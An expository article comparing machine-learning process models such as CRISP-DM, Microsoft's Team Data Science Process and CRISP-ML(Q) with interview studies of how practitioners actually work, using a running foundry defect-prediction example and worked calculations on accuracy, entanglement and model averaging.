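# How machine-learning practitioners work, compared with the process models that describe their work

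## Process models for machine-learning projects and what they claim

A process model is a published description of the phases and tasks that make up a project. The best-known process model in machine learning, where people fit a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, is CRISP-DM (Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining). A European consortium of companies published its first full version in 2000. Microsoft followed with the Team Data Science Process in 2016, and researchers at the company described a nine-stage workflow in 2019. A group from Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Berlin then reworked CRISP-DM into CRISP-ML(Q), where the Q stands for quality assurance. All four start with an organisation's aim, move on to data, and end with a trained model in use. People often confuse the question of whether practitioners (anyone whose job includes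 building, deploying or maintaining machine-learning systems) work this way with the question of whether they would do better if they did.

### A factory quality check

A factory that casts metal parts might want a computer to pick out the defective ones. Its data are records of past parts, such as the temperature of the moulding sand, the length of each machine cycle and perhaps a photograph. Each recorded quantity used in the prediction is a feature. A label is the known answer for one part, in this case an inspector's verdict of sound or defective. In training, an algorithm adjusts a mathematical function, called the model, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model is then used to sort castings. The term "process model" uses the word in a different sense, to mean a description of the work of the people who built the trained model.

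A trained model can score well on old parts only because it has fitted their quirks. The team therefore sets some labelled parts aside before training and scores the model only on those, which is called evaluation on held-out data. The score is trustworthy only if the features contain nothing that will be missing on the production line. For example, clerks might enter a repair code after the inspector has rejected a part. That code would predict defects well in the old records but be useless for a new casting, which has no code yet. Practitioners call this leakage, and Microsoft's *Modeling stage of the Team Data Science Process lifecycle* lists it as a common reason for data scientists to distrust results that look too good.

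Deployment puts the trained model to use, so that it now determines which castings go on and which are scrapped. Monitoring means checking the model's inputs, outputs and effects from then on. This is necessary because of drift, a change in live data, or in what the data mean, that makes a trained model less accurate. For example, a pattern that held last year may no longer hold after the foundry changes its sand supplier or a sensor ages.

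Practitioners do much of the early work in a notebook, a document of code cells that they can run one at a time in any order, with the results shown beside them. If the work has to run unattended every night, someone has to convert it into a pipeline, an automated chain of software steps that turns data into a trained and deployed model.

### CRISP-DM and its idealised order

The car maker Daimler-Benz, the software firm SPSS (then ISL) and NCR, which sold data warehouses, began CRISP-DM in late 1996. All three already practised data mining, the search for useful patterns in stored records. The Dutch insurer OHRA joined them, the European Commission contributed funding, and a special interest group that grew to over 200 members commented on the drafts. After trials at Mercedes-Benz and OHRA, *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000) set out the process model as a step-by-step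 guide.

The founders openly give two motives. Newcomers were learning by trial and error, as they themselves had, and suppliers needed to convince customers that data mining was mature enough to buy. The founders also say the process model is based on "the practical, real-world experience of how people conduct data mining projects". Their evidence is their own projects and the agreement they heard at workshops. This is a reasonable start, but it comes largely from firms with software and services to sell.

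The guide has six phases. In business understanding, the analyst works out what the organisation wants and turns it into a data-mining problem with a plan. Data understanding covers collecting the first data, describing and exploring them, and checking their quality. In data preparation, the analyst selects, cleans, constructs, merges and formats data to produce a dataset the modelling tool can use. In modelling, the analyst chooses a technique, designs a test, builds the model and assesses it technically. Evaluation checks whether the model serves the original business aim and whether anyone overlooked something important. Deployment can range from a written report to a live system across the whole company, and the customer often carries it out instead of the analyst.

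Each phase contains generic tasks, such as "clean data", which Chapman and colleagues intend to be general enough for any project. A specialised task describes how to do a generic task in a particular situation, such as cleaning numeric rather than categorical data. The process instance, the most concrete level, is a record of what people did in one project. The guide covers only the phases and generic tasks, so users have to work out the specialised tasks themselves.

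Chapman and colleagues write that the order of CRISP-DM's phases "is not rigid", that moving back and forth between phases is always necessary, and that discrete steps in a specific order represent "an idealized sequence of events". They left out the many possible routes because drawing them all would have made the process model too complex, and readers who know CRISP-DM only from its diagram may take it for a fixed sequence. The diagram's outer circle represents the new questions and projects that a deployed solution prompts. A study that finds practitioners returning to earlier phases and repeating work is therefore consistent with CRISP-DM.

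*Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of ways to test AI assistants on data work, repeats a complaint from Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2019) that CRISP-DM is fairly linear, like mining metal at a known site, and that it treats data as already collected. The criticism about linearity applies more to the CRISP-DM guide's diagram than to its text. The criticism about data is stronger. The guide includes a task for collecting initial data and allows the analyst to go back for more, but it starts from sources on the project's list of resources. None of its generic tasks covers labelling, which supervised learning requires.

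Because the process model permits any order, no observed sequence of work could contradict it, but other parts of it can be tested. Chapman and colleagues want the generic tasks to be complete, meaning that they cover the whole process and every possible application, and a field study could find regular work that fits none of them. They also relay a rule of thumb for planning how a project's time is divided: 50 to 70% for data preparation, 20 to 30% for data understanding, 10 to 20% each for modelling, evaluation and business understanding, and 5 to 10% for deployment. The lowest figures add up to 105%, so the rule cannot hold as stated for any single project.

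Reports of projects that followed CRISP-DM are weaker evidence than they look. Rajasekaran, Turanoglu Bekar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects*, describe a real version of the factory example, at a foundry that casts powertrain parts for heavy vehicles. They used production records for 571,673 products, quality reports, machine logs and maintenance records. They needed several attempts to trace which sand core (the insert that shapes the inside of a casting) had gone into which defective part, because the production database did not link them explicitly.

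Sound cores far outnumbered defective ones, so they removed sound ones from the data until the two groups were equal in size, then trained on 80% of the rest and tested on 20%. Their better method, a vote among many decision trees, averaged 66.2% accuracy for one core-making machine and 56% for the other, with 41% for one defect type on the second machine. Random guessing would get 50% on such a balanced sample. They call the accuracy acceptable, which seems generous. They gave the company recommendations instead of deploying the model.

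The paper has a heading for each CRISP-DM phase, but that order may come from how the project was written up rather than how the work was done, because Chapman and colleagues tell users to organise the record of a project by the tasks of the process model. Going through the phases also did not produce a model that the foundry used.

### Four process models side by side

Microsoft's Team Data Science Process grew out of problems that company teams had with standardising their projects, collaborating and adopting DevOps (the practice of joining software development and day-to-day operation), according to Gao, Guo and colleagues in *The Microsoft Team Data Science Process TDSP Recent Updates*. The process has five stages and comes with document templates and a standard project structure. Microsoft's *The Team Data Science Process lifecycle* tells teams that they can combine it with CRISP-DM.

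The nine-stage workflow in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) is a simplified picture of how teams at Microsoft work, meant to organise a study of those teams. Each stage is narrower than a CRISP-DM phase.

| Work to be done | CRISP-DM | Team Data Science Process | Nine-stage Microsoft workflow | CRISP-ML(Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the aim | Business understanding | Business understanding | Model requirements | Business and data understanding |
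| Gather and examine data | Data understanding | Data acquisition and understanding | Data collection | Business and data understanding |
| Clean, label and shape data | Data preparation (no labelling task) | No separate stage; shaping features falls under modelling | Data cleaning; data labelling; feature engineering | Data preparation |
| Fit the model | Modelling | Modelling | Model training | Modelling |
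| Test the model | Modelling (technical test); evaluation (business aim) | Modelling | Model evaluation | Evaluation |
| Put it to use | Deployment | Deployment; customer acceptance | Model deployment | Deployment |
| Watch and update it | A planning task within deployment | No stage | Model monitoring | Monitoring and maintenance |

The rows match only roughly. In the model requirements stage, for example, designers decide which product features are feasible with machine learning and which types of model suit the problem. This stage overlaps with business understanding but starts closer to the technology. Studer, Bui and colleagues (2021) go further in *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* and classify the nine-stage workflow as having no business phase.

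The process models differ most on what happens after deployment. In CRISP-DM, the analyst writes a monitoring plan, which should cover what might change in the environment, how to track accuracy and when to stop using the model, but someone else may have to carry it out after the project closes. The Team Data Science Process ends with customer acceptance, when the team confirms that the system meets the customer's needs and hands it over to whoever will run it (Tabladillo, *Customer acceptance stage of the Team Data Science Process lifecycle*). At the foundry, the model builders would therefore be gone by the time the sand supplier changes.

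Microsoft's *Getting AI/ML and DevOps working better together* acknowledges that neither CRISP-DM nor the Team Data Science Process focuses on releasing software and that both involve little contact with an operations team. But a separate Microsoft playbook, *Proposed ML Process*, makes monitoring its final phase and recommends checking for drift. Microsoft thus publishes several process models that end at different stages, so "following the process" can mean different things even within the company.

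There is little dispute that the work is iterative. Amershi and colleagues draw their nine stages in a line for simplicity but say that the work is highly non-linear. In their diagram, teams may return from evaluation or monitoring to any earlier stage, and from training to feature engineering, the choosing and shaping of inputs. Microsoft's *Using MLOps to manage the AI lifecycle* also rejects the idea of a linear process in which each step happens once.

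### What CRISP-ML(Q) changed

Studer and colleagues see two shortcomings in CRISP-DM. It was developed for data mining, which often produces an insight, and it does not provide for a model that makes decisions in real time over years. It also lacks quality assurance, by which they mean checking both how well people carry out each task and the finished product.

CRISP-ML(Q) makes monitoring and maintenance a separate phase because models decay after deployment. The world may change, quickly in the case of a stock market and hardly at all in the case of an elephant's appearance. Sensors get noisier or fail. A software update may change a signal's units without anyone telling the people who run the model, which then makes false predictions from the rescaled inputs. CRISP-ML(Q) recommends comparing live data with the training data, rejecting implausible inputs, and retraining when the likely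 cost of errors outweighs the cost of an update. Each retrained model has to pass evaluation again before it replaces the old one.

They also merged business understanding and data understanding. In their experience the two are hard to separate, because the available data may change what the business can sensibly aim for. A foundry that hoped to predict every kind of defect might find only a handful of labelled examples for most kinds, and it would be better to learn this before setting the goal. Separating the casting experts from the data scientists also raises the risk of building something the business does not need.

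The third change is a risk check for each task. The team defines a specific task from the requirements and constraints of the phase, then asks what could go wrong with it. If a risk is too high to accept, the team picks a method that reduces it and checks again, moving on once the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, when the team measures how well the foundry's model performs, one risk is that information from the test parts has leaked into training. Studer and colleagues advise keeping an additional test set, separate from all data used for training and tuning, opening it only for the final evaluation and never sending it to a partner. A rare defect may also be missing from the test set, so the team tests more extensively and breaks the results down by class of part and by period. If the model misses its success criteria at the end of the phase, the team goes back to an earlier phase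 or stops the project.

This is more concrete than anything in CRISP-DM's six phases, but it works only for risks that someone thinks of, and the team still has to judge what is acceptable. Studer and colleagues did not design the process for safety-critical systems, which they say may need different or additional measures.

### From 3% failures to 97% accuracy

An example that Studer and colleagues use to explain success criteria also shows how much judgement a process model leaves to its users. In the example, a company wants machine learning to improve on a manual quality check that has a failure rate of 3%. The business criterion is "failure rate less than 3%". The minimum criterion for the model is "accuracy greater 97%", where accuracy is the share of all parts that the model judges correctly. The economic criterion is the cost saved per part.

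Suppose 20 of 1,000 castings are defective. A model that passes every casting classifies the 980 sound ones correctly and the 20 defective ones incorrectly, so its accuracy is 980/1,000, or 98%. It meets the 97% criterion without detecting any defects. More generally, if a share *p* of the castings is defective, passing all of them gives an accuracy of 1 − *p*, which exceeds 97% whenever *p* is below 3%.

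A second model catches 18 of the 20 defective parts and wrongly rejects 40 sound ones. It classifies 18 + 940 = 958 parts correctly, an accuracy of 95.8%, so it fails the criterion. Yet only 2 of the 942 parts it lets through are defective, about 0.2%, against 2% for the model that passes everything. The second model avoids 18 missed defects but raises 40 false alarms, so it is the better choice for the factory if a missed defect costs more than 40/18, or about 2.2, times as much as a false alarm. Rajasekaran and colleagues write that in practice a missed defect often costs much more than a false alarm, though they don't quantify the difference. They recommend giving priority to recall, the share of truly defective parts that the model flags. Recall is 90% for the second model and zero for the first.

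"Failure rate" could mean the share of all parts that the model misjudges, the share of shipped parts that are defective, or the share of defective parts that the model misses. For the model that passes everything, these rates are 2%, 2% and 100%. Someone who knows what happens to a bad casting after it leaves the factory has to say which rate matters to the company.

Studer and colleagues call 97% a minimum and suggest that data scientists might go on to optimise the true-positive rate (recall). They also discuss unbalanced data at length under data preparation. Their paper therefore contains everything needed to avoid the mistake, but their criterion as written does not prevent it. Microsoft's *The business understanding stage of the Team Data Science Process lifecycle* suggests, as a model success metric, predicting which customers will leave with an accuracy of "x percent", which has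 the same problem if few customers leave. Chapman and colleagues warned in 2000 that technical success criteria differ from business ones, and that neglecting the business side leads to right answers to the wrong questions, but they did not give a method for avoiding this.

In *From Business Problems to AI Solutions*, Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues (2026) rated how well 18 published approaches, including CRISP-DM and CRISP-ML(Q), support seven steps between a business problem and a specified machine-learning solution. At the step where a business question becomes a machine-learning task, none of the 18 earned the top rating, four gave partial help, and both CRISP process models received the lowest mark. They read the process models as specifying when this translation should happen but offering little on how to do it. In their example, a team that wants to lose fewer customers could predict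 who will leave, predict when they will leave, sort customers into groups, or recommend what to offer them, and each choice needs different data.

The ratings rest on the reviewers' own judgement, although a second reviewer independently rated six of the approaches and agreed closely with the first. The ratings measure whether guidance exists, not its quality. For example, CRISP-ML(Q) earned the top mark for evaluation criteria, which the scheme awards for metrics with thresholds aligned to the business, and a criterion such as "Accuracy greater 97%" would appear to qualify.

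Microsoft's guide to business understanding, which was not among the 18, does include a short list matching questions to tasks: "how much" calls for regression (predicting a number), "which category" for classification, and "is this unusual" for anomaly detection. The list helps once somebody has worded the question, but wording it was the hard part for the foundry.

### Three claims to keep apart

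The literature on process models contains three claims that need different evidence. The descriptive claim is that projects do follow the phases, at least in outline. Chapman and colleagues make this claim when they appeal to how people conduct data mining. The prescriptive claim is that projects should follow the phases. Every process model implies this because it is offered as guidance, and the guidance can be right even if hardly anyone follows it. The causal claim is that following the phases makes projects succeed more often. Microsoft says that a well-defined process for communicating tasks increases the chance of success, and Studer and colleagues write that CRISP-ML(Q) helps organisations raise their success rate.

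The documents that make the causal claim offer little support for it. Microsoft describes its process as tested and proven, and lists publications. The first, the study by Amershi and colleagues, describes how teams at one company work but does not compare projects that used the process with projects that did not. Studer and colleagues draw on practical experience and the literature for CRISP-ML(Q), which Trabelsi and colleagues list as not validated.

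Researchers who study practice mostly begin with semi-structured interviews, bringing a list of topics but following up whatever the practitioner raises. They then code the transcripts by attaching short labels to passages and grouping the labels into themes. Many stop recruiting at saturation, the point where new interviews add no new themes. Trabelsi and colleagues applied the same rule to papers and stopped when the last five had added nothing new. Saturation suggests that a list of themes is nearly complete for the kind of people interviewed, but it doesn't show how common each theme is.

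A survey can estimate that, but its accuracy depends on people's memories and on who responds. Traces, the records that software leaves of work done, such as a pipeline log or a notebook's history, do not depend on memory, but they miss what happened in meetings. All of these provide evidence mainly about the descriptive claim. Testing the causal claim requires a comparison, ideally an experiment in which the researcher randomly decides who uses the process model. Without random assignment, better results at a company that adopts CRISP-DM could be due to more money, cleaner data or more experienced staff.

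## Theoretical reasons for a gap between plans and practice

Researchers had reasons to expect a gap between process models and practice long before the first interview studies of data scientists. Most of these reasons come from anthropology, safety science and software engineering, and would apply equally to software that doesn't use machine learning, such as a payroll system. Engineers at Google later added an argument specific to machine learning, based on how a model learns from data.

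### Plans as resources for action

Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The system's design was based on the idea that people act by carrying out plans, so the system compared users' actions with a prescribed sequence. When events departed from that sequence, users had to sort out the mismatch themselves.

Suchman begins by contrasting two navigators. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off towards an island and responds to the wind, waves and stars. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course. She argues that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, however carefully someone has planned it. People use plans to think about what to do, but the plans don't determine what they do. A plan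 is vague because the planner can't foresee the circumstances, and an account written afterwards leaves out the improvisation.

Suchman compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the detail because the traveller will also be looking at the terrain, but the traveller has to work out how the two correspond. CRISP-DM's generic task "clean data" similarly leaves the details to the analyst. An analyst at the foundry who finds a sand temperature of zero has to decide whether the sand was freezing or the sensor had failed.

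More detailed instructions would not remove the gap between plans and practice. Suchman describes an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down what the speakers in a short conversation had understood. As he demanded more precision, the task grew because each explanation contained new things to explain, and the students gave up. If she is right, a longer process model may settle some decisions but will always leave others to the people who use it.

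### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers make a similar distinction between work as imagined (people's assumptions about how work should go) and work as done. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) traces the idea to French ergonomics in the 1950s. It argues that nobody can prescribe work exactly, because a prescription also assumes the future conditions of the work.

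Mistakes in a plan are harder to correct when the plan is for someone else's work. People who misjudge their own day notice quickly and adjust either the plan or the work, but those who write procedures for others to follow at another place and time get little feedback. The CRISP-DM guide is a procedure of this second kind, because its founders drew on their own projects but wrote for strangers.

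Hollnagel allows that practice can nearly match the plan in highly regular work such as chip production, where companies pay heavily to keep conditions constant. By the same reasoning, a pipeline that retrains a model every night should follow its written description more closely than the exploratory work that came before it.

An analyst who skips a step in a process model may have found a better method or made a mistake, and the gap between plan and practice alone doesn't show which. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, say the terms "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done" allow a comparison without insisting that one side is right.

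### Writing a tidy account of untidy work

Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process* (1986), give seven reasons why no software project proceeds rationally from requirements to finished program. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Developers discover many of the facts they need only while building, and some of those facts invalidate earlier decisions. People can't keep all the details in mind, outside circumstances change, and people make errors. Designers also bring favourite ideas to the project, and budget pressure leads them to reuse software written for something else.

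Parnas and Clements advise teams to fake the ideal process. The team follows the process as closely as it can and writes the documents that the ideal version would have produced. Where information is missing, the document notes the gap where the information belongs. When someone finds an error, the team corrects the document containing it and every later document that depends on it. Parnas and Clements compare this to mathematics, where the published proof is usually much cleaner than the first one found, because readers care about the theorem, not its discovery.

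Scrum Inc., which promotes a method of building software in short cycles, cites the paper as support for adapting along the way instead of designing rigorously at the start. But Parnas and Clements also say that trying to establish the facts before coding leads to better designs and less backtracking.

The comparison with proofs is weaker for machine learning. Failed attempts don't affect whether a proof is valid, but trying many models on the same test data inflates the best score. Suppose a team tests 20 models that guess at random on 100 castings, half of them defective. Each model will score about 50% on average, but the best of the 20 will typically score about 59%. A report that mentions only the best model would make a lucky result look like skill. Parnas and Clements do tell teams to record every design they considered and why they rejected it, and in machine learning that record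 has to include the number of models tried on the test data.

### Conway's law

The computer programmer Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that organisations are bound to produce designs that copy their own communication structures. His article *How Do Committees Invent?*, reprinted in Softpanorama's *Conway law*, represents a system as a diagram with a point for each part and a line between any two parts that exchange something. If different groups designed two connected parts, those groups must have agreed on how the exchange would work, so a line also joins them in a diagram of the organisation. The two diagrams therefore match, except that parts designed by the same group merge into one point in the organisation's diagram.

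His best-known example is an organisation that assigned five people to one compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the article because he had not proved his thesis. The rejection was fair, and he concedes in a footnote that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as a meaningful negotiation between groups. Softpanorama cites later support from Harvard Business School researchers, who found that distributed teams tend to develop more modular products.

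Suppose the foundry has one department to collect data, another to train the model and a third to run it. If Conway is right, the foundry will end up with three pieces of software joined by two hand-offs, where one team passes data, code or a model to another. Returning to an earlier phase is easy when the same people do both jobs, but here the departments would have to renegotiate an agreement. A company that turns the phases of CRISP-DM into departments could therefore end up with the rigid sequence that the guide rejects.

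### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), draw on experience at Google to explain why machine-learning systems are fairly cheap to build but expensive to maintain. Technical debt is future work created by a shortcut taken now, and they stress that it is sometimes worth taking on. Programmers usually limit it by dividing a program into parts with fixed boundaries, so they can change one part without affecting the rest. These boundaries are hard to keep in a trained model because it mixes all its inputs together. They call this problem entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

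A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the foundry wants to predict a defect score, *y*, from sand moisture and sand temperature. All three have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Moisture and temperature have a correlation of 0.8. The defect score equals the true moisture, so temperature has no effect of its own.

The model predicts *y* as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the moisture sensor's reading and x₂ is the temperature. Training chooses the weights w₁ and w₂ that make the average squared error as small as possible, which means solving two equations:

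w₁ · Var(x₁) + w₂ · Cov(x₁, x₂) = Cov(x₁, y)

w₁ · Cov(x₁, x₂) + w₂ · Var(x₂) = Cov(x₂, y)

Var stands for variance. Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, which equals the correlation when both variances are 1.

With an accurate sensor, the equations are w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1 and 0.8w₁ + w₂ = 0.8. The solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the model does not use temperature.

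Now the sensor ages and adds random noise with a variance of 0.36. Only Var(x₁) changes, from 1 to 1.36, and the first equation becomes 1.36w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1. The second equation gives w₂ = 0.8 − 0.8w₁. Substituting this into the first equation gives 0.72w₁ = 0.36, so w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.4. If the foundry removes the sensor, the second equation alone gives w₂ = 0.8.

| State of the moisture sensor | Weight on moisture | Weight on temperature | Average squared error after retraining |
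|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Removed | – | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The thermometer and the relation between temperature and defects stayed the same. The weight on temperature rose because temperature carries indirect information about moisture, which becomes useful once the direct moisture reading is poor.

Suppose the people preparing the data had tested temperature while the sensor was accurate, found a weight of zero, dropped the feature and signed off their phase. Once the sensor became noisy, the best model without temperature would have an average squared error of about 0.26, against 0.18 with it. Dropping temperature would have been right only while the sensor was accurate, because the value of one feature depends on the state of the other. Sculley and colleagues extend this principle to the learning algorithm's settings, the sampling method and the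 selection of data, so a change in any of these can invalidate a decision made in another phase.

Because of entanglement, a team cannot approve data preparation once and then treat it as settled while the rest changes. The team can still approve a fixed combination of data, code, settings and trained model. CRISP-ML(Q) follows this approach by requiring every retrained model to be evaluated again.

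Correcting a sensor can make a model's predictions worse. If a moisture sensor always reads two units too high, the model learns to subtract two. When a technician recalibrates the sensor without telling anyone, every prediction comes out two units too low. Researchers who study data work call early data problems that compound into later damage "data cascades".

Sculley and colleagues consider training separate models and combining their outputs as one remedy, but this creates another dependency. Suppose two models each have an average squared error of 4, and their errors average zero and are unrelated. Averaging their predictions reduces the error to (4 + 4)/4 = 2. A team then reduces one model's error to 3, but its mistakes now resemble the other model's, with a covariance of 2. The combined error rises to (3 + 4 + 2 × 2)/4 = 2.75, even though one model has improved and the other has not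 changed.

The slogan overstates the case. If moisture and temperature were uncorrelated, the second equation would not contain w₁, and changing the moisture sensor could not change the weight on temperature. In models that multiply features together, however, even uncorrelated features can affect how the model uses each other. Sculley and colleagues assert that no inputs are ever really independent, but they do not measure how strongly inputs are entangled in practice. KDnuggets' *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems* (2015), a commentary on an earlier paper by the Google group, suggests that design decisions may reduce entanglement. It is more pessimistic about the tight coupling between data collection, preprocessing and tuning, steps that different people often manage.

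### What would count against each argument

| Argument | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans are resources (Suchman) | Competent teams with the same process model work differently for local reasons, and their later reports are tidier than records made at the time | Records from dissimilar projects match the plan step by step |
| Work as imagined (Hollnagel) | The gap is wider when outsiders write the guidance, and narrower in regular work | Teams depart just as far from rules they wrote for themselves |
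| Faking a rational process (Parnas and Clements) | Teams discover requirements while building, and have to backtrack | Substantial projects often finish without revising their initial requirements |
| Conway's law | Software divides where teams divide | Software divides along technical lines, whatever the team structure |
| Entanglement (Sculley and colleagues) | Changing one input shifts the use of others by more than merely repeating the training does | Such changes stay local in most deployed models |

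Suchman's argument is the hardest to test. If a project followed its plan exactly, she could still say that people had adjusted skilfully to keep to it. The predictions in the table are therefore narrower than her theory, and a study that refuted them would not refute all of it.

Of these reasons, only entanglement depends on learning from data, although ordinary engineering has hidden dependencies too. Softpanorama gives the example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, lost because one team used US customary units and another used metric. But compilers and similar tools can trace dependencies between pieces of code, while Sculley and colleagues found such tools far less common for data. The point about discovering facts late probably also applies more strongly to machine learning, since a team often can't tell whether its data will support a prediction until it has trained a model.

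Learning systems also cast doubt on Conway's assumption that if two parts of a system exchange something, their designers must have talked. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers", teams that take a model's predictions from a log file and feed them into their own system without telling anyone. The foundry's purchasing department might start ranking sand suppliers by predicted defects in this way. The model's builders would not know that their next update would change the ranking, and a diagram based on who talks to whom would omit the link between the two systems.

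### The case for an idealised process model

These arguments don't imply that projects would go better without a process model. Hollnagel points out that managers have to imagine work to schedule and staff it. A process model can also serve as a checklist, whatever order people work in. A team that trained its model before agreeing on a business aim can still use the checklist to notice that nobody has written a monitoring plan.

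A standard procedure helps in teaching because a newcomer facing a large project knows where to begin. Parnas and Clements add that it makes it easier to move people and ideas between projects, measure progress and have outsiders review the work. These benefits depend on a shared vocabulary. Parnas and Clements recommend describing each step by the document or other product it should yield and the criteria that product must meet, because a reviewer can check a product without knowing how the team arrived at it. Bharadwaj (2003), in *How to Fake a Rational Design Process using the SCR Method*, develops this idea with software tools that help assess the quality of each product.

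The evidence for these benefits is thin. Parnas and Clements, who helped to develop the approach, chose a single success as their example, a requirements document for aircraft software that testers were still using years after the software went into service.

The requirements document would also be hard to reproduce for machine learning, because in the ideal process it gives the correct value of every output as a mathematical function of conditions in the outside world. Sculley and colleagues observe that machine learning is needed exactly where nobody can express the desired behaviour in software logic without relying on external data. The foundry needs to train a model because it can't write a formula for a defective casting. It can specify which castings to test the model on and how many missed defects it will accept, but those choices depend on data the team may not have seen when it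 writes the requirements.

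## Case studies that compare the process models with work inside companies

From 2019 onwards, several research groups compared CRISP-DM and related process models with real projects, mostly by interviewing the people who had worked on them. The projects generally contained the phases of CRISP-DM, but they differed from the model in tasks that its guide mentions only briefly, in how often teams had to revisit the business aim, and in how much they depended on departments outside the project.

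### Work that the process models understate

For *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised: An Exploratory Study in Fintech* (2020), Haakman, Cruz and colleagues interviewed 17 people at ING, an international bank with 38 million customers. Seven were data scientists, and the rest included engineers, an architect and two model-risk advisers. The researchers asked each person to describe a recent project, sorted their notes into themes, and compared the result with CRISP-DM, the Team Data Science Process and Microsoft's nine-stage workflow. They also checked the interviews against the bank's internal documents, which showed, for example, that feasibility studies were standard across ING but that the documentation templates some teams used were not available to the others.

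They concluded that the process models had overlooked five elements. The first was data collection. Teams at ING had to request sensitive data formally, and every dataset had a rating that determined how strictly it was controlled. In some projects only data scientists could see critical data, and their colleagues saw just the model's specification. Even with permission, a team that wanted to learn from system logs had to obtain them from every relevant system, in formats it could not change.

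A feasibility study is an early trial that helps an organisation decide whether to continue. At ING, everyone with a stake in the project met after the first round of work and asked whether the model would solve a business problem, whether it complied with ethics and governance rules, and whether it was worth the cost. Three interviewees said this first round fits badly into the short, fixed work cycles of agile software development, because the team spends a long time on the data before it has a model to show.

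Documentation at ING sets out a model's purpose, method, assumptions and limitations, and colleagues review it as they would review code. Auditors of ordinary software mostly examine the code, but they can't learn from a trained model's code why the team chose that model or what it should not be used for. One interviewee, an IT manager, said that people spend 70% of their time writing documents to show that their code complies with the rules, though nobody measured this. Three others said that work on data takes up most of a project, which is hard to reconcile with the 70% figure.

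The fourth element was monitoring. Data science teams had built their own dashboards, partly because each model needed different measures, and sharing a dashboard with other teams would have taken more engineering than they could spare. ING had no bank-wide monitoring tool.

The last element was model risk assessment, in which a separate team reviews whether the bank may use a model and under what conditions. ING had long done this for economic and statistical models, but its reviewers did not at first know enough about machine learning to judge trained models with confidence. Each new version of a model also needed at least new documents and a manual audit, so the reviewers would not be able to keep up with a pipeline that retrained a model every night.

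Four of the five tasks that Haakman and colleagues describe as overlooked appear in at least one of the three process models, so "overlooked" is too strong a word for them. The CRISP-DM guide by Chapman and colleagues includes a task for collecting initial data, an instruction to check that analysts are allowed to use the data, an analysis of costs and benefits, and a monitoring plan. It also requires a written report from most tasks. Haakman and colleagues note that the nine-stage workflow already covers data collection and monitoring. Only the independent model risk assessment is absent from all three models. The other four findings are about emphasis, since a task that gets one paragraph in the guide can be among the slowest parts of a project at a bank.

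ING's rules also narrowed the choice of methods before modelling began. Teams that used sensitive data had to train their models on the bank's own computers, which had no outgoing internet connection, and could install only packages the bank had audited. One data scientist found waiting for approval of new tools frustrating. Projects that used public data, such as stock prices, could use outside cloud services. Interviewees also said that in most situations regulation ruled out models that nobody could explain. In CRISP-DM, the analyst lists the available software and any technical constraints, but there is no task for getting a new package approved.

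### Going back to the business question

In *Adapting the CRISP-DM Data Mining Process*, Plotnikova, Dumas and Milani examined six projects at a Northern European bank whose central data-mining department recommended CRISP-DM but did not require it. They read the project files and held eight interviews with data scientists and project managers. All six projects had followed the main phases of CRISP-DM, so the model described the work correctly in outline. But the interviewees reported many returns to the business understanding phase, which one described as "spread over the whole duration of the project".

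The clearest case was a project to divide retail customers into small groups with similar characteristics, which ran from 2017 to 2019 in three of the bank's regions. This is unsupervised learning, meaning that the data have no labels showing the correct groups. A team doing this work therefore cannot count its mistakes the way a team predicting defective castings can, and has to ask somebody whether the groups are useful.

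Several business departments had an interest in the groups, and the data miners kept going back to them to discuss the scope. The calculations had several layers, which led to further rounds. New regulations and compliance requirements then forced the data miners to go back again, which nobody had planned.

Evaluation depended on the departments too. Statistical measures can show whether groups of customers are distinct, but one interviewee pointed out that distinct groups may be useless to the business, while some that overlap may be interesting. For example, customers who withdraw cash unusually often might be easy to separate from the rest but of no interest to the department that sells mortgages. The team could find out whether a group was useful only by showing its results to the people who would use them. Plotnikova and colleagues do not report how often or when the team returned to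 earlier steps, so the project shows why teams go back but not how much of their time it takes.

The projects that predicted which customers would buy a product went back to earlier stages less often, although a small mistake about the target at the beginning could force a team to start again. A project to rebuild an existing model for categorising payments had to start almost from scratch. The team already understood the data behind the first version, but its new preparation tools required different data sources.

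Plotnikova and colleagues identified 18 perceived gaps in CRISP-DM. They grouped 15 of them into six categories: dependencies between phases (three gaps), business or technical requirements that emerge during the work (five), types of method or result that CRISP-DM supports poorly (three), testing in real settings (one), planning how people will use the model (one), and privacy and regulation (two). The other three are "process gaps" about governance, quality checks and resources.

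The teams had worked around most of these gaps. One project merged business understanding, data understanding and data preparation. Others asked about deployment early, after learning that a model had to respond very quickly or that front-line staff needed simpler displays than managers. Teams tested models in real business settings before relying on them. Some planned their work in two-week cycles with short daily meetings. Colleagues reviewed one another's work against checklists covering privacy, the business goal, the input data, the modelling method and the code.

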